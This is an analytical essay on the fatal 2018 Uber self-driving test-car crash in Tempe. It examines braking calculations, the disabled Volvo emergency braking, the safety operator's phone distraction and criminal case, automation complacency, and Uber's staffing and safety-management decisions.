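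The car was traveling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 meters per second, and the pedestrian was 22.3 meters ahead. Braking at its full capability of 0.92 g, the car would have stopped in about 21 meters (68 feet), roughly 5 feet short of her. If the automated driving system (ADS) had immediately braked at its maximum of 7 m/s², the car would have hit her at about 7.8 meters per second (√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3)), or 17 mph. An impact at that speed has about a fifth of the energy of one at 39 mph.

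The jerk limit greatly changes the result. When deceleration builds up steadily from zero, the speed lost after a given time is half the jerk multiplied by the time squared. The car would have reached Herzberg in a little over 1.2 seconds, before its deceleration reached 7 m/s². It would have lost only about 8.5 mph and hit her at about 35 mph.

| Braking assumed | Start (seconds before impact) | Result |
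|---|---|---|
| Slowing for the turn, as recorded | n/a | Impact at 39 mph |
| 0.92 g at once | 1.2 | Stops about 5 feet short |
| 7 m/s² at once | 1.2 | Impact at about 17 mph |
| 7 m/s², jerk limited to 20 m/s³ | 1.2 | Impact at about 23 mph |
| 7 m/s², jerk limited to 5 m/s³ | 1.2 | Impact at about 35 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | 0.2 | Impact at about 37 mph |

By this arithmetic, removing the one-second delay, which critics have focused on most, would have achieved little while the jerk limit stayed in place. Under that limit, braking that began 1.2 seconds before impact would have taken only about 4 mph off the recorded impact speed. If the brakes had built up from the slight deceleration already under way for the turn, the reduction would have been about 9 mph, for an impact at 30 mph. Removing both the delay and the jerk limit would have taken off about 22 mph. The delay still mattered,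 because by the time it ended the car was so close that even immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have made almost no difference.

Changing any one of the rules alone would have done very little:

- Without action suppression, the ADS would have found at once that it could not prevent the collision within its limits, and would have moved straight to the alert and gradual slowdown.
- With a higher jerk limit, stopping in time would still have required more than 7 m/s², so the ADS would still have waited for a second.
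- With permission to brake merely to soften the crash, it would have started 0.2 seconds before impact, and the jerk limit would have allowed almost no braking in that time.

Uber ATG changed all three braking rules before it resumed testing in December 2018. It shortened the suppression period in stages while checking the effects, then removed it entirely. It allowed the ADS to brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision, and it raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which lets deceleration reach 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds. In the idealized case, the revised rules would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph even if the software had recognized the danger no earlier.

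Real brakes would have done somewhat worse than these figures because they take time to reach full force. In the best case, the car would have stopped with 5 feet to spare, which is less than it travelled in a tenth of a second. With a delay of 0.2 seconds before full braking, it would have hit Herzberg at about 14 mph.

However, the calculations treat her as standing at the point of impact, although she was walking. Braking at once at 7 m/s² would have delayed the car's arrival at that point by about 0.4 seconds. At her pace of roughly 6 feet per second, she would have walked another 2 to 3 feet in that time. The damage to the car was slightly toward the passenger side, the side she was walking toward, so those few feet might have turned the collision into a glancing one, though the record is not precise enough to be sure.

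These results are consistent with the NTSB's calculation that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop, because that figure is the duration of the whole stop. A car braking steadily to a halt covers half the distance it would have covered at its original speed, so the last chance to begin a full stop came about 1.1 seconds before the actual impact. The NTSB correctly stated that braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection would have prevented the crash, but braking could have begun about a second later and still prevented it.

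### Why Volvo's system was off

The Volvo XC90 came standard with a collision avoidance system called City Safety. It warned the driver of an imminent collision and braked if the driver did not respond. The version in the test car could detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals as well as vehicles.

City Safety, the factory braking system, worked normally when a person drove one of Uber ATG's cars. It switched off automatically when the operator engaged the ADS, so it no longer protected pedestrians while the experimental software was driving. Volvo had given Uber ATG the access to its systems that made this automatic shutoff possible. The air bags and seat belt pretensioners stayed active.

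Uber ATG and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons for regarding the systems as incompatible. Both companies' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The car's brake module was also not designed to decide which command took priority if Volvo's AEB and the ADS both sent one.

Both are real engineering problems. A car whose radars interfere with each other may brake for nonexistent objects or miss real ones. But the two companies could solve both problems. After the crash, Uber ATG moved its radars to a different frequency, where they still worked effectively without interfering with Volvo's. The companies also agreed which brake command would take priority in different circumstances if the two systems conflicted. When testing resumed nine months after the crash, Volvo's collision warning and AEB stayed on while the ADS was driving.

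The repair does not show how hard an earlier fix would have been, or whether anyone at Uber ATG had proposed one. Uber ATG was not testing on public roads during those nine months, so its engineers could work on the problem without delaying a test program. Still, both companies knew that Volvo's AEB was off and why, which left the question of what would replace it.

According to the NTSB, the ADS was worse at some aspects of collision avoidance than the Volvo AEB it replaced, because it braked at less than full force and only when braking would prevent a crash. Volvo's AEB was not running on North Mill Avenue, so how much difference it would have made can only be estimated.

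### Whether Volvo's system would have prevented the crash

In August 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group backed by insurers, examined how automatic emergency braking and better headlights might have helped (*Status Report*, 2018). David Zuby, the institute's chief research officer, said that Volvo's system would have prevented the crash or made it less severe, according to Claims Journal (2018). He accused Uber of choosing "to forgo a safety net" while it taught an unproven system to drive.

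The title of *Fatal Uber self-driving crash would have been avoided* (2018) presented avoidance as certain, but Zuby told Claims Journal only that the death might not have occurred. The same article reported a separate IIHS argument that braking as soon as Uber's sensors detected something would have given the software more time to identify Herzberg and given her time to finish crossing. That is plausible for this crash, but it concerns the ADS rather than Volvo's AEB. Braking for every unidentified object would also produce the false alarms that Uber ATG was trying to avoid.

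The NTSB described a simulation that Volvo ran for the investigation. Volvo's engineers modeled 20 versions of Herzberg's movement, varying her walking speed and crossing angle based on the video from the car. In each version she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. She counted as detected on a collision course once she was fully within the radar's range and the camera's field of view, at 50 meters (164 feet).

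In the simulation, City Safety warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of the 20 versions by slowing enough for her to walk out of its way. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The warning would have sounded 2.3 seconds before the ADS's alert. An operator who looked up promptly would have had some chance to brake or steer before the AEB intervened, but Volvo did not include any response to the warning in these results.

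The simulation's main weakness is its assumption that the sensors worked ideally. City Safety would have had to recognize a person pushing a bicycle across a road at night, and the ADS never classified her correctly even with far more sensors. In a dissertation on automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists, Haus (2021) noted that such systems depend heavily on detecting a person with enough time or distance to act. The 1.4 seconds in Volvo's model leave little room for a late detection. In an idealized calculation, full braking from that moment stops the car about 17 feet short of her, and a further delay of about a quarter of a second would use up that margin. Volvo also had an interest in the result, because it made the system and a good showing would help separate its product from Uber's.

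Speed is another difficulty, because City Safety could avoid or mitigate collisions with pedestrians and cyclists only when the car was going 43 mph or less. The car was recorded at 43.8 mph 1.5 seconds before impact and 43.2 mph at 1.2 seconds, so it was probably going about 43.6 mph when the simulated braking began. The NTSB did not explain how Volvo's model handled this. The difference may be due to rounding, since a limit set at 70 km/h would be 43.5 mph. Even a strict 43 mph limit might only have delayed the braking, because the car was slowing for its turn and dropped below that speed about 1.1 seconds before impact, but by then full braking could barely have stopped it in time. If the route had gone straight, the car would have stayed above the limit.

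The NTSB also noted that City Safety could reduce the car's speed by up to 28 mph for a pedestrian and 30 mph for a cyclist. Slowing by 30 mph from 43.6 mph would leave the car going more than 13 mph, which is hard to reconcile with simulated impacts below 10 mph. The cap is easier to reconcile with the 17 simulations in which the car avoided Herzberg, since it did not have to stop to do so. If the car had braked fully from 1.4 seconds before impact and slowed by 28 mph, it would have reached the impact point about a second later than it did. Herzberg would have walked about 6 feet farther by then, probably far enough to be clear of the car.

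Physical tests avoid some of the simulation's assumptions. Euro NCAP, the European program that rates the safety of new cars, had not tested the XC90 since introducing its pedestrian braking tests, so the NTSB looked at its 2017 results for the Volvo S90, a sedan with the same generation of technology. The S90 avoided adult dummies walking or running across its path at every speed tested, up to 60 km/h (37 mph). It avoided a child dummy running out from behind parked vehicles at speeds up to 40 km/h, and hit it at reduced speed in faster tests, up to 60 km/h. Euro NCAP also listed the system as working in low light.

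These results show that Volvo's AEB could handle a crossing adult, but the tests did not cover the conditions in Tempe. A car needs about 40 percent more distance to stop from 44 mph than from 37 mph, and the test dummies were not pushing bicycles. Sari, Brookes and Avery wrote in *AEB Performance in the UK* that Euro NCAP had added pedestrian tests in 2016 and would have cyclist tests by 2018, so the S90's rating predates any test with a bicycle.

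Later results also give some reason not to assume that such systems always stop in time. In a daytime test reported in IIHS's *2026 Volvo S90*, which covers models from 2022 onward, a car approaching a crossing child dummy at 25 mph slowed by only 12 mph before hitting it. The test involved a different scenario and a later car, so it provides little direct evidence about the Tempe crash.

The closest physical test came from Thatcham Research, a British organization that advises insurers and manufacturers and belongs to Euro NCAP. On a closed course, it drove a standard XC90 of the same model year, at the speed of the Tempe car, toward a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle across a street. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a significantly lower speed. The test is better evidence than the simulation on the simulation's two weakest points, because real sensors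 had to detect the dummy and the car was traveling at the right speed. The NTSB's summary does not give the number of runs, the share that ended in a collision or the impact speeds. The agency judged that a standard XC90 with its safety systems on "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash.

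## The view that the operator's inattention caused the crash

Volvo's emergency braking was off and Uber's software withheld emergency braking, so only the person in the driver's seat could have stopped the car. That person was Rafaela Vasquez, 44, who had worked for Uber ATG as a vehicle operator since June 2017. The case against her is that she had a clear view of Elaine Herzberg and enough time to brake, but failed to see Herzberg because she was looking down instead of doing her job.

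The NTSB ruled out most of the circumstances that might have excused the operator. She had a valid license, had completed her training and understood how the ADS worked. She had time for about seven hours of sleep the night before, and investigators found no evidence of fatigue. Nobody tested her blood, but a police officer trained to recognize drug impairment examined her at the scene and found no grounds for a test. The car had no mechanical defect. Uber ATG had never reprimanded her and had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

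### What the cameras and phone records show

A camera facing the driver's seat recorded Vasquez throughout the trip. The car spent almost 39 minutes on public roads before the crash and was moving for 31.5 of them. NTSB investigators found that she spent 34 percent of that moving time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down toward the bottom of the center console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, enough time for a car at the 45 mph speed limit to travel about a third of a mile. It came on the previous lap, on the same section of North Mill Avenue where the crash later happened.

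The operator looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. Seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. About 6 seconds before impact, she looked down again for 5 seconds as Herzberg was crossing, a risk she had already taken repeatedly that night.

The Tempe police reached similar results from the same video. According to KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018), they counted more than 200 glances at the same spot in 22 minutes. Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022), based partly on interviews with Vasquez, put her average downward glance at 2.56 seconds. Two hundred glances of that length would take about eight and a half minutes, or 39 percent of the 22 minutes, close to the NTSB's figure for the whole trip.

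Streaming records suggest that the talent show *The Voice* held her attention. Hulu, a video service, told police that her account was streaming it from 9:16 p.m. to 9:59 p.m. The crash happened at 9:58, 39 minutes after the car reached public roads, so the stream began a few minutes before the car got there. About 15 minutes before the drive, the camera had recorded her taking a phone from a backpack and placing it at the bottom of the console, out of the camera's view.

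Uber ATG prohibited phone use in its test cars. Trainers taught new operators the rule in their first week, and the company classed a violation as a "critical" infraction, punishable by dismissal. A poster in the Tempe garage showed a driver staring at a phone, with the words "It Can Wait." Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that Vasquez knew the rule. Arizona law also barred anyone driving a vehicle from watching broadcast television or video, although a lawyer could dispute whether Vasquez was "driving" while software controlled the car.

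### Whether an attentive operator could have stopped the car

Vasquez's inattention caused the death only if an attentive driver would have prevented it. The NTSB therefore worked out what such a driver would have seen from her seat, and when.

Nothing blocked the view between the driver's seat and Herzberg from the moment the sensors detected her. But the car was then still under a highway overpass, at the end of a long, gentle curve. Drivers in a curve do not usually scan outside their own lane, so the NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might have missed her at that point.

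The car left the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the crash site. Herzberg had just entered the left through lane, and she would have been in view of a driver looking normally along the straight road. The NTSB calculated that maximum braking within 1.9 seconds of that moment, or 3.5 seconds of the sensors' first detection, would have stopped the car short of her. The agency concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, likely enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

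Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, drew a less damaging conclusion from the same numbers. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, they asked the court to send her case back to a grand jury. They subtracted the car's 2.1-second stopping time from 3.9 seconds, which left 1.8 seconds for her to see Herzberg, understand the danger and react. They also stressed that the NTSB had written only that she would "likely" have had enough time.

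The subtraction makes the driver's margin look smaller than it was, since the Volvo needed only about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph. The other 173 feet gave her about 2.7 seconds to respond. The table repeats this calculation for other response times, assuming the car holds 44 mph until the brakes reach full force.

| Time from leaving the curve to full braking | Result |
|---|---|
| 1.9 seconds | Stops about 50 feet short |
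| 2.5 seconds | Stops about 11 feet short |
| 3.0 seconds | Impact at about 24 mph |
| 3.5 seconds | Impact at about 38 mph |

American highway designers conventionally allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to notice a hazard and begin braking. An ordinary driver who took that long would have stopped just in time, and most drivers who are paying attention respond faster. A driver who took 3 seconds would have hit Herzberg, but with well under half the energy of the actual impact.

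Those results assume a person who is already driving. Marc Green's *Death By Uber Part 2*, part of his four-part review of the crash from the standpoint of human factors (the study of how people perceive and work with machines), argued that the police had misjudged both how far away Vasquez could have seen Herzberg and how quickly she could have reacted. *Death By Uber 3* added that the police relied entirely on data from conventional drivers, although people who supervise automation respond more slowly. Earlier in the trip, Vasquez took 3 seconds to take the wheel after the ADS warned her that it was disengaging. That alert may not have been urgent, so her response time is a poor measure of how fast she could have braked for a pedestrian, but it does suggest that a supervisor who was watching the road without expecting to act could have used up the whole margin.

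This objection weakens the claim that attention would certainly have saved Herzberg, but it has little force against the NTSB's more careful finding, which also allows for a less severe collision. An operator watching the road could also have sounded the horn or begun to slow before she was sure what was ahead, and Uber ATG had trained its operators to keep a foot above the brake pedal.

### Why the dashcam video misled early viewers

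Many people first formed an opinion of the crash from a video in which Herzberg appears suddenly out of the dark. After studying the recordings, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that any driver, human or automated, would have struggled to avoid a woman who "came from the shadows right into the roadway." The police then released the footage on Twitter. That May, a columnist at the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking wrote that nothing could have prevented the death because there had been no time to react. He changed his mind after the police published their investigation in June.

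The video was dark because of the limits of the fleet-monitoring camera that recorded it. The NTSB warned that the night conditions, the resolution and the quality of the lens made the video unlikely to show what Vasquez could have seen. The human eye adapts to dim light and can pick out shapes beside a bright street lamp that a modest camera records as black. Police found that five of the six street lights near the site were working, and the closest was 47 feet from the point of impact.

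Phoenix New Times, a local newspaper, filmed the road with a GoPro at the same hour about a week later and recorded more light than Uber's video showed. It also cited a report by Wolf Technical Services, whose experts could not explain why Uber's video was so underexposed. The GoPro footage cannot settle how dark the road was, since a consumer camera may also make a scene look too bright, and observations by people at the site are better evidence.

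Four nights after the crash, a police officer of about Herzberg's height stood in dark clothes along her likely path, holding a bicycle. A second officer drove the crashed Volvo toward her and reported seeing her from 637 feet before the impact point. The test overstates what a driver would notice, because the officer was going only 5 mph and knew where to look. But for the NTSB's analysis to hold, Vasquez needed to see Herzberg from only 243 feet, and NTSB investigators who attended the test found that the street lights illuminated Herzberg's path well enough for a driver to see her from that distance.

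### Vasquez's account and the dispute over the phones

On the night of the crash, Vasquez told police that she had seen Herzberg only "right at impact." Two days later, when officers came for her phones, she first said she had only had her work phone in the car. She eventually handed over two phones, a work phone in a black case and a personal phone in a metallic one.

In April 2018 the operator spoke to NTSB investigators for three hours. She told them that her personal phone had been in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat, and that just before the crash she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded problems with the ADS. The tablet's data contradict this. She did not touch the tablet after re-engaging the ADS 19 minutes and 12 seconds before the crash, and during that time it displayed nothing that needed her input.

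Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, later gave a different account. They said the phone near her right knee was her work phone, and she was reading messages on Slack, a workplace messaging app that Uber required operators to monitor while driving. They also said *The Voice* was playing on her personal phone, which lay elsewhere, and that she was only listening to it through the car's speakers. They cited an Uber document as evidence that the company allowed operators to listen in this way.

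| | Vasquez's 2018 interview | Her lawyers' motion | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal phone | In her purse | Apparently on the front passenger seat, playing audio | Hulu's records show a stream throughout the drive |
| Work phone | On the passenger seat | At the bottom of the console, near her right knee | Video shows her putting a phone there before the drive |
| What she was looking at | Uber's tablet | Slack messages on the work phone | No tablet use in the last 19 minutes |

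Some of the physical evidence supports the lawyers' account. A police detective noted that the phone the operator took out at the start of her shift had a black case. The lawyers added that the video shows her placing this phone by her knee, and that after the crash she reached toward the passenger seat for a phone with a shiny metallic cover. Phone data show that she made her calls after the crash on her personal phone. Only that phone had Hulu installed.

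This casts doubt on one detail of the NTSB's probable cause, in which the agency specified that her "personal cell phone" had distracted her. The camera did not capture the screen. The agency knew that she had put a phone at the bottom of the console and that her account was streaming a show, and it inferred that she was watching the show on that phone. If the lawyers identified the phones correctly, the inference was wrong, unless she swapped them during the drive.

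The evidence that she was reading Slack is weaker. The app was on both phones, and her lawyers believed that the police's 2018 extraction software could not detect Slack messages, so the extraction neither confirms nor refutes the claim. The NTSB's list of an operator's duties does not include monitoring a phone, and Uber ATG's policy banned phone use. Her lawyers' version conflicts with her own interview, in which she said the work phone was on the passenger seat and she was attending to the tablet. The explanation changed after the tablet data had discredited her first one, though a frightened person may misremember such details a month after a fatal crash.

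The pattern of her glances also does not show whether she was reading a message feed or watching a television show. Short, frequent looks fit both, since a person can mostly listen to a show and only sometimes watch it. Investigators thought she seemed to smirk at times, but either activity could explain that.

Other statements in the motion are less reliable than its account of the phones. Kratter and Morrison wrote that Vasquez had completed the loop 73 times without encountering a jaywalker. This is hard to reconcile with what she and other operators told the NTSB, unless all the jaywalkers she met were on other routes. They also wrote that her conduct "barely cracked NTSB's top ten concerns," apparently because her inattention first comes up in the ninth of the agency's 19 findings. But the findings follow the order of the analysis rather than ranking concerns, and the first lists things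 that were not factors in the crash.

Which phone she was looking at matters more to her guilt than to the cause of the crash. Either way, her eyes were off the road for 5 of the last 6 seconds. But if she was reading work messages because her employer required it, Uber directly created the distraction, and a theory centered on her personal misconduct is much weaker.

### The criminal case

The day after the crash, police obtained a warrant for Vasquez's phones that listed vehicular manslaughter as the crime under investigation. In a report released in June 2018, they called the crash "entirely avoidable." They calculated that she could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg if she had been watching the road.

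In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that the state would not bring criminal charges against Uber. The company had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after her death, and it later settled with her parents and son. In August 2020, nine months after the NTSB published its findings, Maricopa County prosecutors presented evidence against Vasquez to a grand jury. The grand jury indicted her, the only person charged over the crash, for negligent homicide with a dangerous instrument, which carried a prison term of four to eight years.

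Negligent homicide in Arizona requires criminal negligence, a gross deviation from the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Kratter and Morrison argued that prosecutors had let the grand jury compare Vasquez with the driver of an ordinary car, when it should have compared her with someone monitoring an automated one. They complained that the jurors never heard the NTSB's findings about automation complacency, the removal of the second operator or the disabled Volvo brakes. They also argued that the prosecution rested on the false premise that Vasquez was watching *The Voice*.

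The comparison the lawyers wanted is fairer, but it does not obviously favor her. Watching the road was most of what an automated car's supervisor had to do, so a supervisor who looked at a phone neglected nearly the whole job, not just one part of it as a driver would. The lawyers also argued that distraction cannot be a gross deviation from reasonable care if it is a typical consequence of automation. But common conduct can still be grossly negligent, as some speeding is. A court would have had to consider how far her conduct went beyond the lapses that anyone in her seat could be expected to make.

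In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Green objected in *Death By Uber 1* that Uber had escaped all liability, which is true of criminal liability but overlooks the settlements. Because of the plea, no jury weighed the competing accounts of the phones or decided what standard of care applied to someone supervising an automated car. The conviction establishes that she put someone at risk, but not that her inattention was the main reason Herzberg died.

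### Automation complacency

The main objection to blaming Vasquez is that people are bad at the job Uber gave her. The NTSB wrote that research consistently shows "humans are very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. This problem is usually called automation complacency.

One definition of complacency that the NTSB quoted, from a NASA report, describes it as a kind of self-satisfaction that leads to poor vigilance. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey described it more neutrally, in terms of attention. When an automated task competes with other tasks, people shift their attention to the others, so they miss failures of the automation. The review found this effect in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. On that account, Vasquez's experience and good record would have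 given her little protection.

This conclusion rests partly on a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, which the NTSB cited. Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines for malfunctions, and they had to step in whenever it missed one. For some participants, the system caught a fixed share of malfunctions, either 87.5 percent or about 56 percent. For others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had a fixed rate were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those whose system switched rates.

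The result fits Uber's test program in one important respect. The car had signaled Vasquez to take over only once in 39 minutes, and she had completed the route 73 times with the ADS driving. A former operator in Pittsburgh told Wired that staying alert was easier in the early "wild bronco" days, when the cars often made dramatic mistakes. As the software improved, the work became duller and the mistakes harder to anticipate.

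In another respect the experiment counts against her. When the participants only had to monitor the system, they detected its failures very efficiently, whatever its reliability. Complacency appeared only when they also had to steer and manage fuel. The NTSB likewise noted that complacency is weaker in simple tasks. Vasquez had no steering to do, and although Uber ATG had given her the tablet to operate, she did not use it in the last 19 minutes. If she was watching a show, she had chosen the competing task herself, but if she was monitoring Slack on Uber's instructions, her situation was much closer to the participants'.

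Half-hour laboratory sessions may also understate the problem. Uber's operators worked alone for hours on repetitive loops, and watching for rare events is tiring even without a second task. Evidence from real cars suggests that many people eventually find a distraction. When Google let employees test its automated cars on their commutes in 2013, they typed on phones, curled their eyelashes and slept, although the company had told them to watch the road. Google ended the trial within weeks and decided to develop cars that would not need a human to take over.

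Several Uber operators had similar lapses. On his first day alone in a car, Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, took a photo with his phone at a red light and reported himself. When managers showed him the video, he saw that he had kept typing after the car started moving, which he did not remember. In early 2018 Uber fired Flavio Beltran, the Tempe operator who had designed the "It Can Wait" poster, for taking a picture of a plane's contrail. Both men told Wired that they would not have done it with a colleague in the car. Anecdotes from people who lost their jobs are weak evidence about the effect of working alone, but Caplinger's case shows that an operator may not know how much he is looking at his phone.

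Even the word "complacency" may place too much blame on Vasquez. Green argued in *Death By Uber 4* that such terms belong to folk psychology and locate the fault inside a person's head, when the cause lies in the task. He also accused the NTSB of contradicting itself by explaining at length why people in her position lose vigilance and then naming her failure as the probable cause. The contradiction is less clear than he suggested, because an investigator can identify the lapse that led directly to a collision and also hold that such lapses were predictable. But a statement that lists one employee's phone use first, and the arrangement that made her inattention likely second, encourages readers to treat the phone use as the real cause.

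### The moral crumple zone

Critics believe Vasquez became what Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that a human operator in an automated system may similarly take the moral and legal blame for its failures, which protects the system and the company behind it. The operator is easy to blame because she is close to the accident, even if she had little control over how the system behaved.

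The aftermath in Tempe fits this description. Three days after the crash, Uber's representatives told the police and federal investigators that the software had recognized Herzberg but done nothing to avoid her, and that avoiding her was Vasquez's job. Uber ATG had designed its emergency response around that expectation, yet the ADS did not alert Vasquez until 0.2 seconds before impact. The police needed Uber's help to interpret its proprietary data, so a company with an interest in the outcome helped investigate its own employee. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but declined to charge the company. In a civil suit by Herzberg's daughter, which a court later dismissed, even the state of Arizona argued that Uber was liable for its employee's actions.

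Vasquez also had very little influence over the conditions she worked in. She did not set the braking rules, choose the loop or decide to send operators out alone. Her lawyers stated that she did not know Uber had turned off the Volvo's emergency braking or that Uber's software made no allowance for jaywalkers. The second claim is hard to assess, because the NTSB reported that operators learned about the system's limitations in training, but it did not list which ones.

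But Vasquez had more control over the car than the phrase "barely controls" implies. Touching the brake, the accelerator or the steering wheel would have disengaged the ADS at once. She had to see a woman crossing a lit road and press a pedal, whereas operators in some famous accidents had to diagnose a malfunction or choose between conflicting instruments. Elish's argument is stronger on how blame was divided afterward than on whether the crash would have happened if Vasquez had been looking up, since a person can be blamed too much for a death she could have prevented.

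### Whether the distraction was a choice

Those who hold Vasquez responsible reply that complacency, a loss of attention, does not explain her decision to stream a television show. The timing supports them, since the stream began before the car reached a public road and so cannot have been prompted by the monotony of that drive. She had also placed a phone where she could see it but the camera could not record it. Beltran, who had lost his own job over a single photograph, rejected any comparison with her conduct. He told Wired that watching a phone for seconds at a time was "going above and beyond not doing your job."

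Complacency can develop over months as well as minutes, so the timing is less decisive than it looks. An operator who has watched the software complete the same loop dozens of times may trust it before she starts the car, and bring entertainment for that reason. Landsberg explained it this way when he asked why anyone would look at a phone 23 times in three minutes and answered that she had already made the trip 73 times successfully. The reply also assumes that she was watching the show, which her lawyers denied.

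Within two pages, the NTSB called the operator's 26.5-second glance "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction" and then concluded that her prolonged distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency." Both descriptions can be true if complacency made looking away seem safe and she still chose to do it. But the agency did not show that complacency typically leads to distraction this extreme. The research it cited concerns people who miss failures while busy with assigned tasks, and none of the studies it described measured how many would start watching a television show.

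Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber ATG identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule. It fired nine and retrained the rest. Eighteen is a small share of a workforce that numbered 254 in Tempe alone, but supervisors rarely reviewed videos of operators and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. No one had reported Vasquez, and investigators found no sign that anyone had watched a recording of her before the crash. The true number of operators who regularly looked at their phones is therefore unknown. If few did, a different operator would probably have saved Herzberg's life, but if the habit was common, the same crash could easily have happened with someone else at the wheel.

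## The view that latent conditions at Uber's self-driving unit caused the crash

Rafaela Vasquez worked alone, and nobody at Uber ATG appears to have checked how she behaved in the car before the night of the crash. Managers had made working alone and the lack of checks normal months earlier. A follower of James Reason would say that decisions like these explain the crash better than her phone use does, because they left the company dependent on one person's attention, with no reliable way of knowing when it failed.

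A weakness at Uber ATG supports this view only if it resulted from something people decided or neglected before March 18 and removed a protection that could have mattered that night. The table lists five candidates.

| Decision or practice | Date | Apparent reason | Protection it weakened | Time dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator per car instead of two | September to October 2017 | A tablet had simplified logging, and the company wanted to run more cars | A colleague who might notice a hazard or a phone | About 5 months |
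| Restricting emergency maneuvers | November 2017 | Hard braking or swerving could itself cause a crash | The software's own emergency response | About 4 months |
| Rarely reviewing cabin video | By April 2017 | The company encouraged operators to report themselves and one another | Detection of habitual distraction | At least 11 months |
| No safety manager or formal safety plan | Start unknown; the unit dates from 2015 | The head of operations had the duties, and the company had separate policies | A check on how decisions affected one another | Up to 3 years |
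| Seldom testing operators for drugs | By June 2017 | None given | Detection of impaired operators | At least 9 months |

The decision to turn off Volvo's emergency braking also belongs on the list, but the NTSB did not date it.

### From two operators to one

The NTSB did not name the managers who merged the two jobs in each test car into one. Uber ATG called the change an operational decision that let it increase the number of cars. The company had recently fitted the cars with a tablet that let an operator log an event in one or two touches, so it thought one person could both watch the road and keep the log.

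That was a reasonable argument about workload, but it left out other benefits of having a second person in the car. The NTSB noted that a colleague can spot hazards and that their presence reminds the operator to do the job.

The old two-person crew gave less protection than the phrase "second operator" suggests. The "event tagger" in the passenger seat had a laptop to look at and might have missed Elaine Herzberg too. The better reason to think that removing the tagger mattered is that a tagger could have noticed the driver looking down almost eight times a minute.

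Vasquez began training as a tagger. Uber ATG switched her to the single-operator role on October 25, 2017, less than five months before the crash.

The NTSB also concluded that the change had increased the demands on the remaining operator, who now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. A software engineer told Business Insider, which investigated the unit in November 2018, that this was like operators "watching their cellphone 10 to 15% of the time." But Vasquez did not touch the tablet in the last 19 minutes, so it cannot have distracted her. If the staffing change contributed to this crash, it was probably because she was alone.

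### Supervision that waited for a complaint

A camera in every Uber ATG car recorded the operator, so the company could already check whether lone operators were watching the road. The company told investigators that managers checked the videos at random. It could not show how often, because it kept a record only when a check revealed an infraction. It conceded that checks were infrequent and usually followed a report.

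Regular checks would not have taken long. With 254 operators and 16 supervisors in Tempe, each supervisor oversaw about 16 people, and watching five minutes of each person's driving every week would have taken about 80 minutes. Almost any five minutes of Vasquez's last drive would probably have revealed the problem. But the NTSB analyzed her glances only for that drive, so it is unknown whether a supervisor would have seen the same thing a month earlier.

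Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators violating its phone rule, a sign that the rule was failing. Its disciplinary policy called for dismissal, but the company retrained half of them. The NTSB did not date the individual violations, so they cannot show whether phone use became more common once operators worked alone.

The NTSB also criticized Uber for putting the rule in a general policy booklet, when many companies would have operators sign it separately. This seems a minor weakness in this case, since Vasquez knew the rule.

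### Nobody in charge of operational safety

Uber ATG had no safety division and no manager dedicated to assessing the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was responsible both for running the test program and for deciding whether it was too dangerous. The company had no formal safety plan and no written procedure that assigned responsibility for assessing risks.

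Uber's self-driving unit did have some safety staff. According to a techyes article (2019), NTSB documents mentioned a technical system safety team, and Uber argued that its policies, procedures and engineering practices together could be considered a safety plan. That is a fair reply to the claim that the unit had no safety rules, but separate policies do not give anyone the task of working out how a change in one part of the program affects another.

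Two decisions in the autumn of 2017 show why that task mattered. In November, shortly after Uber moved to single operators, several engineers said in an email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. According to the email, which Business Insider viewed, such maneuvers were risky if the operator did not take over and other drivers were not attentive, so "it is better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation." A few weeks later, the engineers restored some of the car's ability to swerve but not its ability to brake hard.

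The email's wording resembles the NTSB's term "action suppression," so the email probably records the introduction of that rule or an early form of it. If so, within about two months the company halved the number of people in each car and began to rely more on the one who remained. Either decision would have been easier to defend alone. A safety manager would have been the obvious person to compare them, and the NTSB found that Uber ATG lacked mechanisms for assessing risk.

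### Whether "safety culture" explains the crash

The NTSB traced these weaknesses to an inadequate safety culture. Blaming the crash on that culture is circular if the crash is the main evidence that the culture was inadequate.

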